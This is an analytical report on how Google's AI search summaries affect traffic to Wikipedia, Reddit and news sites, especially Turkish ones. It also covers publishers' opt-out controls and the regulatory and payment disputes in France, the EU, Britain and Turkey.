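Experiments with browser extensions are too small to show what happens to a particular website. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) examines Wikipedia, which publishes how many visits each article gets from search engines. The study uses the difference in when countries got AI Overviews, which reached the United States in May 2024 and Germany and France later.

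The researchers used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group exposed to something with the change in a group that wasn't. The exposed group is English Wikipedia, which gets about 40% of its traffic from the United States. The unexposed groups are the German and French editions. The researchers matched about half a million English articles with German articles on the same subjects, and a similar number with French ones. The table shows average monthly visits per article from search engines.

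| Articles | December 2023–April 2024 | May–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, matched with German | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English, matched with French | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

The English articles fell from 4,222 visits to 3,559, a loss of almost 16%. German articles also lost 10.8% of their search visits, although few of their readers could have seen an AI Overview, which suggests that AI Overviews caused only part of the English loss. If the English articles had followed the German ones, they would have fallen to about 3,764 visits. The actual figure was 5.45% lower than that. The same calculation with the French articles gives 4.82%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million visits a month.

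This is much less than the experiment's 39.8%, but the experiment counted only searches with an AI Overview. The Wikipedia figure also includes visits from countries without the feature, from searches that didn't trigger it and from other search engines. If the whole loss had come from American readers, their visits would have fallen by about 14%.

The calculation assumes that English and German traffic would have changed by the same percentage without AI Overviews. In tests of this assumption, the researchers found no significant drift between the editions before May 2024, and no effect when they pretended that the launch had happened in March. Their most demanding test gave a weaker result. It measured how far the editions could have drifted apart for other reasons before the finding became uncertain. The limit was about 40% of the largest shift seen before the launch for German, and 35%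 for French, so a new shift as large as the earlier one could account for the result.

The seasons may also have affected the comparison. The months before the launch run from winter to spring, and the months after it include the summer. American students have a longer summer holiday than German ones, so English Wikipedia might lose more readers in those months every year. The study has less than half a year of data from before the launch, which is too little to rule this out. OpenAI also gave free ChatGPT users a better model in May 2024, which could have affected English speakers more.

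The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of comparison. The estimated loss against Japanese articles was 16.53%, about three times as large, although that comparison covers a shorter period. An earlier version of the study put the loss at about 15%, the figure Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) cite in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*. All the estimates show a loss, but its exact size is uncertain.

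### Reddit gained, until people could ask follow-up questions

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite effect on Reddit, a discussion site. Google includes Reddit's adult communities in its ordinary results but keeps them out of its AI answers, so the researchers could compare about 71,000 general communities with about 34,000 adult ones. After AI Overviews expanded to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the general communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%.

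The study counts comments, not visits, so it doesn't show that AI Overviews sent Reddit more readers. The adult communities are also an imperfect comparison. Their comments fell during the period, and this decline accounts for just over a quarter of the estimated gain. If the decline had some other cause, the true gain was smaller.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on what people want from a page. A summary can give the capital of France, but someone who wants to know what living in Paris is like may still want to read the whole discussion. The researchers used a Gemini model to classify the communities as fact-based or experience-based, then looked at what happened when Google expanded AI Mode worldwide on 21 August 2025. The table shows the estimated number of extra daily comments per general community.

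| Type of community | After AI Overviews | After AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-based | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Experience-based | 17.2 | 4.6 |

Before AI Mode, experience-based Reddit communities gained more than twice as many comments as fact-based ones. Afterwards this advantage disappeared, though both types still had more comments than they would have had without AI Overviews. The researchers argue that users who can ask AI Mode a follow-up question such as "what about with small children?" have less reason to look for a discussion on Reddit.

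The explanation makes sense, and the decline did begin when AI Mode arrived. But AI Mode was then available only in English and had far fewer users than AI Overviews. It is unlikely to have removed the whole advantage by the end of the year, so something else may have contributed. The study gives some reason to expect that a Turkish forum such as Ekşi Sözlük will benefit less than Reddit did at first, because Turkey got both features at once.

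### Google's reply

Google has answered complaints about lost traffic by saying that it still sends websites a very large number of visitors, and that visits from pages with AI Overviews are better.

Nick Fox said in May 2025 that "the web is thriving". In July 2026 he wrote that Search sends billions of clicks to websites every day and that its AI features send billions every week, according to ICODA's *Google Says It Sends Billions of Clicks* (2026). Both statements could be true even if AI Overviews had cut traffic by 40%, because a total doesn't show how many clicks websites would have received without them. If "billions" meant the same number in both cases, the AI features would account for about one click in seven. In the American experiment, links inside AI Overviews produced about 8% of all clicks, according to an article by Agarwal and Sen about their results.

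In the experiment, any extra searching prompted by AI Overviews did not make up for the lost clicks. On searches that had an AI Overview to show, people made about 16 organic clicks in two weeks when they saw it and between 23 and 24 when they didn't. Pichai has credited AI answers with strong growth in queries, but the experiment found no such increase. People with AI Overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks and people without them about 93, a difference that could easily be chance, though the study is too small to exclude a modest rise.

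Google's claim about quality is easier to test. Elizabeth Reid has described the remaining clicks as "higher-quality clicks", with longer visits and a stronger intention to buy. If AI Overviews mainly removed pointless visits, the remaining ones should last longer on average. Agarwal and Sen's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* reports that people in both groups spent similar amounts of time on the websites they visited and were about equally likely to leave within ten seconds or go back to the results. The experiment didn't measure purchases or subscriptions, so Google could still be right about those, but Google would have to publish its own data to show it.

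Google also rejected Pew's study, saying it had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". This criticism is a reasonable warning against reading the Pew figures as cause and effect, but it is less convincing as a defence of AI Overviews now that a randomised experiment has found a similar reduction.

Google has much better data than any of these researchers. It could hide AI Overviews from a random sample of its users in every country and count the clicks. Agarwal told Seufert that Google must have done this already.

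### Where the Turkish figure of 50% came from

Turkish news organisations began to warn of large losses within weeks of the launch. On 11 March 2026, Gazete Vatan's *Google'ın tepki çeken yapay zeka kararı! Gazetecilik tehlikede mi?* (2026) said that some news sites had lost up to 50% of their visitors after AI Mode arrived. It attributed the figure to "observations" in the European Union, but that passage does not identify who made them or which sites they covered.

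Eight days later, Üsküdar University published an interview with Süleyman İrvan, the head of its journalism department, who predicted that traffic would fall by at least 50%. İrvan also said that traffic growth in Britain had slowed from 26.3% to 3.7%, which would still be an increase.

The closest published figures are American. Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) reported that traffic to HuffPost and Business Insider had fallen by around 40% in a year, and traffic to CNN by about 30%. These are estimates from the data company Similarweb. They cover visits from every source, and the declines have many possible causes. Tobitt's *US publishers see traffic boost for breaking news from Google Discover* (2026) reported that organic search traffic to 64 publishers fell by 42% after AI Overviews launched, but this simple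 before-and-after comparison doesn't rule out other causes either.

The 50% may also come from misreading Pew's finding that people clicked about half as often when they saw an AI Overview as a claim that websites lose half their visitors. Suppose a newspaper has 100,000 visits a day, of which 50,000 come from Google Search. If 20,000 of those come from searches that will now show an AI Overview, a 40% loss on them is 8,000 visits, or 8% of the newspaper's total. Even if it lost all 20,000, its traffic would fall by only 20%.

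Ünal's *Google'da arama trafiği yüzde 60 azaldı* (2026), published in the newspaper Yeni Şafak in September, contains the same confusion. Its headline says that search traffic fell by 60%, but its summary says that the click rate of the first result fell by up to 60%. Most visits to a website don't come from searches that show it as the first result below an AI Overview.

### What anyone has measured in Turkey

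The only substantial Turkish measurement is from SEOs Diners Club (2026), a newsletter by the Istanbul search consultant Mert Erkal. He compared ten websites' daily clicks from Google with their level from 1 to 17 February, just before the launch. Clicks were down 17% in March and 33% in June. The sites' average position in the results hardly changed, so lower rankings do not explain the fall.

The effect varied by subject. The share of people who clicked after a site appeared in their results fell by about 60% in finance and insurance and by about 36% in education. For travel, Erkal used estimates that the largest sites had lost about 8% of their search traffic.

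One would expect this pattern if AI Overviews were answering people's questions. But Erkal had no comparison group and a baseline of only 17 days, and he acknowledges that the change from winter to summer may have affected the results. Ramadan, when many people in Turkey change their daily routines, also began within a day of the launch and overlapped with much of the period covered by the March figure. In finance, the sites appeared in more searches than before, which can lower the share of clicks even if people click just as often in the searches where the sites already appeared.

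Erkal found AI Overviews on 59% of the searches he tested. If each one reduced clicks to Turkish websites as much as in the American experiment, total clicks would fall by about 24%. He reports a 33% decline, so either the effect is stronger in Turkey or part of the decline has another cause, but ten sites are too few to tell which. Erkal is a consultant who sells advice on how to appear in AI answers, though he describes his methods openly and publishes monthly updates.

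*Rekabet Kurumu harekete geçti! Google'ın yapay zeka özetlerine "adil paylaşım" freni* (2026), on the news site Haberler, reports that the Turkish Competition Authority ordered interim measures because Google's AI summaries could reduce news sites' traffic and income. Hürriyet Daily News gives no Turkish traffic figure, but it cites a Reuters Institute survey in which media executives expected search traffic to fall by 43% over three years. The Authority's concern and the executives' estimate are both forecasts, so neither shows how traffic to Turkish sites has changed.

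France had neither AI feature until 22 July 2026, five months after Turkey began to get them. A better study could compare how search visits to Turkish and French news sites changed over those months, as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did with Wikipedia. It would need the publishers' own data, including at least one earlier year to allow for Ramadan and the school holidays.

### Visitor numbers and official advertising

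Some Turkish news sites that lose visits could lose support from the Press Advertisement Institution (Basın İlan Kurumu), which distributes official advertisements, as well as revenue from other advertising. İrvan said that since 2022 the institution has supported local news sites that meet its criteria. He warned that falling traffic would soon leave many of them unable to qualify, and asked the institution to revise the criteria.

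Official advertising therefore seems to depend partly on visitor numbers, though İrvan didn't give the minimum or explain how the institution counts visitors. A fixed minimum would make even a small loss serious for a site just above it. In a hypothetical case where the minimum is 10,000 daily visitors, a site with 10,500 that lost 8% of them would fall to 9,660 and lose all its official advertising.

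İrvan also pointed out that Turkish news sites depend heavily on clicks and Google advertising and have few paying subscribers. The same percentage loss of search visits would probably hurt a Turkish site more than an American newspaper with many subscribers, which can keep much of its income.

### How far the American results apply

AI Overviews work the same way in Turkey as in the United States and usually appear in the same place on the page, so they very likely reduce clicks there too. The size of the loss is harder to predict because the experiment covered only desktop computers, and many people in Turkey search on their phones. A summary fills more of a small screen, which could make the loss larger, but phone users may also click less even without a summary.

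If an AI Overview in Turkish is vague or awkward, people have more reason to open a website. But the everyday reasoning tests suggest that current models understand Turkish well, so poor answers probably won't protect Turkish publishers much. In Brazil, where people search mainly in Portuguese, news sites lost at least 20.6% of their traffic, according to a study described in the OECD's *Google's AI Overviews Reduces News Site Traffic by 20.6% in Brazil* (2025). That page is an AI-generated summary with little detail on how the figure was calculated.

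The share of searches with AI Overviews rose from 15% to 43% in a year, according to Similarweb data that Küstür reported in *Google Yapay Zekâ Özeti arama alışkanlıklarını değiştiriyor* (2026). Websites lose more visits as the summaries spread, even if each summary takes no more clicks than before. In the experiment, the loss was also greater among people comfortable with AI tools, and their number is likely to grow. However, Sen thinks some people may learn to scroll past the summaries.

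The main result of the experiment doesn't apply directly to the 53 languages added in February, because people who want an AI answer in one of these languages have to use AI Mode. Probably only a small share of searches went there in its first months, so the loss of visits should have been small. It could grow quickly if Google adds AI Overviews in these languages, since people would then see AI answers without choosing to.

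Some of the lost visits would be to websites in other languages. A Wolof speaker who asks AI Mode about a vaccination may previously have searched in French, in which case a French-language health site would lose the visit. Faroese and Estonian speakers are more likely to have used local sites. A small language may have only two or three news sites that cover a subject in depth, and if one of them closed for lack of readers, Google would have fewer pages to draw on for its answers.

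## What publishers can refuse and whether they are paid

A news site that loses readers to AI answers can try to keep its articles out of them or get paid for them. In July 2025 keeping them out was barely practical. To stay out of AI Overviews, a site had to either leave Google Search entirely or forbid Google to show extracts of its text, which also left its ordinary search results with less text. Klaudia Jaźwińska, who studies AI and journalism at Columbia University, slightly exaggerated when she told Michigan Public that leaving Search was the only way. In 2026 Google added a control that applies only to the AI features in Search.

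### Four ways to refuse

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves running | Cost in visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking Google's crawler | Google reading the site for Search, including AI answers | Whatever models have already learned from the site | Nearly all visits from Google Search |
| Forbidding snippets | Extracts in ordinary results and use of the text in AI answers | The headline and link in ordinary results | Less attractive ordinary results, no links in AI answers |
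| Google-Extended | Use in training Gemini models and in the Gemini app's answers | Ordinary results, AI Overviews and AI Mode | None in Search |
| "Search generative AI" setting | Use and links in AI Overviews and AI Mode | Ordinary results and model training | No links in AI answers |

Googlebot, Google's crawler, collects pages for both the ordinary results and the AI answers in Search. A site can block it in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, but the block can't remove the site from the AI answers or the ordinary results alone.

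Snippets are the lines of text under a link. A site can shorten or block them page by page, so a Turkish newspaper could block them on its Galatasaray match reports and allow them on its other pages. Those reports would then appear in ordinary results with only a headline, next to rivals' reports with a sentence or two under theirs.

Google-Extended is a line in robots.txt that works worldwide, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*. But it covers Gemini outside Search, so a newspaper that uses it may still find its articles in AI Overviews.

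Google's newest control is a setting in Search Console, its free service for website owners, that lets them exclude their sites from AI features. Google announced it on 3 June 2026 in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* and tested it first in Britain. Sites are included unless their owners opt out. PPC Land (2026) reported in July that excluded pages normally disappear from AI features within a day or two. At that time the setting applied to a whole domain, so a newspaper couldn't withhold its match reports and leave its opinion columns in. Schwartz (2026) noted in *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice* that the setting for one part of a site can override the setting for the whole, so sites divided into subdomains may have more choice.

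Turkish sites should have all four controls. The first three don't depend on the country, and Google released the new setting to everyone worldwide at the end of August, according to *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026), which doesn't mention Turkey by name. If Turkish newspapers got the setting then, they already had it when the Competition Board ordered Google in October to let them refuse. The order would still matter because it gives legal force to Google's promise not to punish those that refuse.

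### Does refusing cost visibility?

Google says that it doesn't use the opt-out setting to rank results outside its AI features, and that sites that opt out get no visits from those features. French newspaper publishers say that opting out reduces their visibility. Both accounts can be true, since a site can lose visibility in the AI features without being ranked lower in other results.

Refusing also doesn't bring back the readers a newspaper has lost. If one newspaper withdraws its report on why Galatasaray lost, Google can still write an AI Overview from other newspapers' reports and place it above all the ordinary links. The newspaper that withdrew still has to compete with the overview for readers, but no longer has a link in it.

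The hypothetical newspaper had 50,000 daily visits from Google Search and lost 8,000 of them to AI Overviews. If 8% of its remaining 42,000 visits come through links inside the summaries, roughly the share in the American experiment, refusing to appear in them puts about 3,400 more visits a day at risk. The loss would be smaller than that, because some of those readers would click on the ordinary link instead. But the newspaper would recover the 8,000 visits only if so many other publishers refused that Google stopped showing a summary. The main exception is an exclusive story, because Google may have nothing else to summarise until other sites rewrite it.

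Publishers who opt out could also lose more as Google changes the page. Southern (2026) points out in *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* that Google introduced the setting just as Top Stories, a box of links to recent news, began to appear inside AI Overviews. Google's promise covers only results outside the AI features, so it protects publishers less as those features take up more of the page.

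On 1 December Google added clicks to Search Console's report on AI features, which had previously shown only how often a site appeared, according to Schwartz (2026) in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*. A Turkish newspaper can therefore see how many visits it would put at risk by refusing to appear in these features, but not how many people read a summary and never clicked.

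### Why France waited

Neighbouring rights strengthen French publishers' position by letting them authorise platforms to reuse their content online and be paid for it. The EU created these rights for press publishers in a directive of April 2019, and France was the first member state to put them into national law, that July. Google responded by announcing that it would show extracts only from publishers who let it do so for free.

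In April 2020, the French competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, ordered Google to negotiate with publishers. It fined Google 500 million euros in July 2021 for failing to comply. In June 2022 it accepted seven commitments from Google, binding for five years and renewable once.

In March 2024 the regulator fined Google another 250 million euros. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Related rights*, Google had broken four of the seven commitments, including the one to negotiate in good faith, and had failed to cooperate with the trustee who monitored them. Google did not contest the facts, which allowed it to settle.

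Part of that case concerned Bard, the chatbot that later became Gemini. Google had used press content to train Bard's model without telling the publishers or the regulator. It also offered publishers no way to keep their work out of Bard without affecting how it appeared elsewhere on Google. AI Overviews would have faced almost the same objection if Google had launched them in France without a separate opt-out.

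Google left France out of the European expansion of AI Overviews in March 2025 and never published a reason. Soumillon (2026) reports in *Google va lancer ses AI Overviews en France cet ete* that Sébastien Missoffe of Google France confirmed before the eventual launch that the company had been in talks with the regulator. The talks and the two fines make it very likely that publishers' rights delayed the launch. The evidence for this is much stronger than for Turkey, where there is no public record of similar talks.

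### The French launch and the complaint

On 30 June 2026, Journal du Net's *Google va déployer ses fonctionnalités d'intelligence artificielle AI Mode et AI Overviews* reported that the French launch would come with commitments on paying publishers. Three weeks later, on launch day, Journal du Net reported in the headline *Google lance AI Overviews en France sans concertation* that Google had gone ahead without consulting publishers.

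Google had published instructions for its opt-out two days earlier. Announcing the launch, Reid said website owners could control how their content appeared. But many French publishers couldn't opt out on the first day, because Google had not yet released the setting to everyone.

The Alliance de la presse d'information générale, which represents France's general newspapers, complained to the regulator on 11 August. In its statement, which the picture-agency association CEPIC published in English as *Google's AI services* (2026), the Alliance says Google offered publishers an update to their existing licence, with withdrawal as the only alternative. The Alliance says it objects to Google launching the new features before negotiating, not to the features themselves. It doesn't say how much Google would pay under the updated licence.

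Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026) reported that the complaint asks the regulator to enforce the 2022 commitments. That may be easier than deciding whether neighbouring rights cover AI answers. The rights were designed for headlines and extracts shown beside a link, but an AI Overview can convey the main points of a match report without repeating a sentence of it. Publishers can reply that Google needs their text to write the answer, even if the answer repeats none of their wording.

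According to PPC Land's (2026) report on the complaint, no French court or regulator had settled this question by August. The regulator's president, Benoît Cœuré, had sided with the publishers in July, saying that protected content in AI Overviews "must be subject to remuneration under neighbouring rights". His remark, made at a press conference rather than in a ruling, suggests that Google will have a hard time persuading him.

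The regulator can decide the narrower complaint without answering that question, because it only has to establish whether Google negotiated openly and in good faith. Time may still be a problem, since the Alliance complained about Meta in September 2025 and got an interim order about ten months later. At that pace, an order against Google would come in June 2027, shortly before the commitments are due to expire, though the regulator could renew them.

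The Alliance also cites an estimate by Arcom, France's media regulator, but the two English accounts of it conflict. CEPIC reports that AI summaries cause 33% to 38% of the traffic that sites lose, while PPC Land reports that they reduce traffic by 33% to 38%. Under CEPIC's version, a site that lost 20% of its visitors would have lost only about 7% because of AI summaries, so the figure is of little use without Arcom's own explanation.

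### The European Commission's investigation

On 9 December 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google used the work of web publishers and YouTube creators for AI without paying them fairly or giving them a workable way to refuse. Three groups, including the Independent Publishers Alliance, had complained about AI Overviews that June.

In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they would use Google's new opt-out setting and what would influence their decision, with replies due by 28 August. Their answers could determine the outcome of the case, according to *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. If most publishers say that opting out would hurt them too much, the Commission will have reason to doubt that the setting solves the problem.

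The investigation was still open at the end of October, when five more French groups, including those for magazines and the specialist press, filed their own complaint. Burnod (2026), in *Google AI Overview*, reports that it covers both AI Overviews and AI Mode. According to Rijo (2026) in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, the groups added evidence from the French launch, and Google could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

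### Britain's rules

Britain has gone further than the Commission in setting out what Google must do. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed a binding requirement on 3 June 2026, the day Google announced the new setting. Most of it came into force on 3 December, so it is too early to tell how well Google is complying.

The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* requires Google to let publishers withhold their content from both training and grounding, in Search and in other products such as Gemini. Google can't rank publishers lower in the ordinary results for refusing, or get the same content from another source. It must also clearly credit the content it uses and tell publishers how users engage with it.

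The requirement already obliges Google to let publishers exclude a single section of a website, such as its sports pages. From 3 March 2027, publishers must also be able to exclude individual pages. A newspaper could then withhold its match reports from AI answers but keep its opinion columns in them, without losing snippets for either.

The CMA defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so the rules cover Turkish newspapers and travel blogs too. But they apply only to answers shown in the UK, so they would not protect a Turkish newspaper's articles when someone searches in Turkey.

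The requirement doesn't oblige Google to pay anyone. The CMA said in its announcement that the right to refuse would strengthen publishers' negotiating position. This is most plausible for publishers whose work Google can't easily replace. A small site that publishes widely available football scores, for example, has little to bargain with.

### What Google pays

Google has begun to pay some publishers through an AI contribution pilot that covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* reports that the payments depend on how much each publisher's content contributes to the answers.

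Most participants receive small payments, about 0.1% of their advertising revenue, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*. Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026) relays that one publisher earned more than $1 million in a year and another earned $50,000 to $60,000. At a rate of 0.1%, the first publisher would have advertising revenue of over $1 billion, so the rate probably varies a lot. Participants also find the payments hard to predict and to check against Search Console, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*.

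A payment of 0.1% would hardly matter to the hypothetical newspaper that lost 8% of its total visits. If its advertising revenue fell in proportion, it would lose 80 times as much as it received.

Google pays publishers in a separate Google News pilot for new features such as AI-written overviews of articles. It named nine partners, including Der Spiegel, the Guardian and Kompas, when it announced the pilot in December 2025 in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training*, citing The Information, says that Google asked publishers joining the pilot for broad rights to use their content.

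Google has been firmer about training. Its representative Roxanne Carter told the UK parliament that the company would not pay for content used to train models, Digiday reported, though she didn't rule out paying for other AI uses. Danielle Coffey, who heads the American trade group News/Media Alliance, replied that Google's willingness to pay was irrelevant if the law required payment.

### What Turkish publishers can claim

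Turkey is outside the EU, so the 2019 directive gives its publishers no rights. They can hold copyright in their articles under Turkish law, but it is unclear whether they have a right like the French one to be paid by platforms.

Turkish publishers may still get paid through competition law, since the Competition Board's interim measures, unlike the British rules, also cover the value of their content. A French publisher can argue that Google owes it money because the law gives it a right to sell, but a Turkish publisher without such a right would have to rely on the Board's view that Google's terms are unfair. The Board could drop the measures if it finds no infringement.

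It is not publicly known which Turkish publishers, if any, have an agreement with Google that covers AI answers. None of the nine partners Google named in its News pilot is Turkish, though Google said there were others. Turkish media have covered the AI contribution pilot, for example in DonanımHaber's *Google, yapay zeka arama sonuçları için yayıncılara ödeme yapacak*, but it has not been established whether any of the roughly 100 participants is Turkish.
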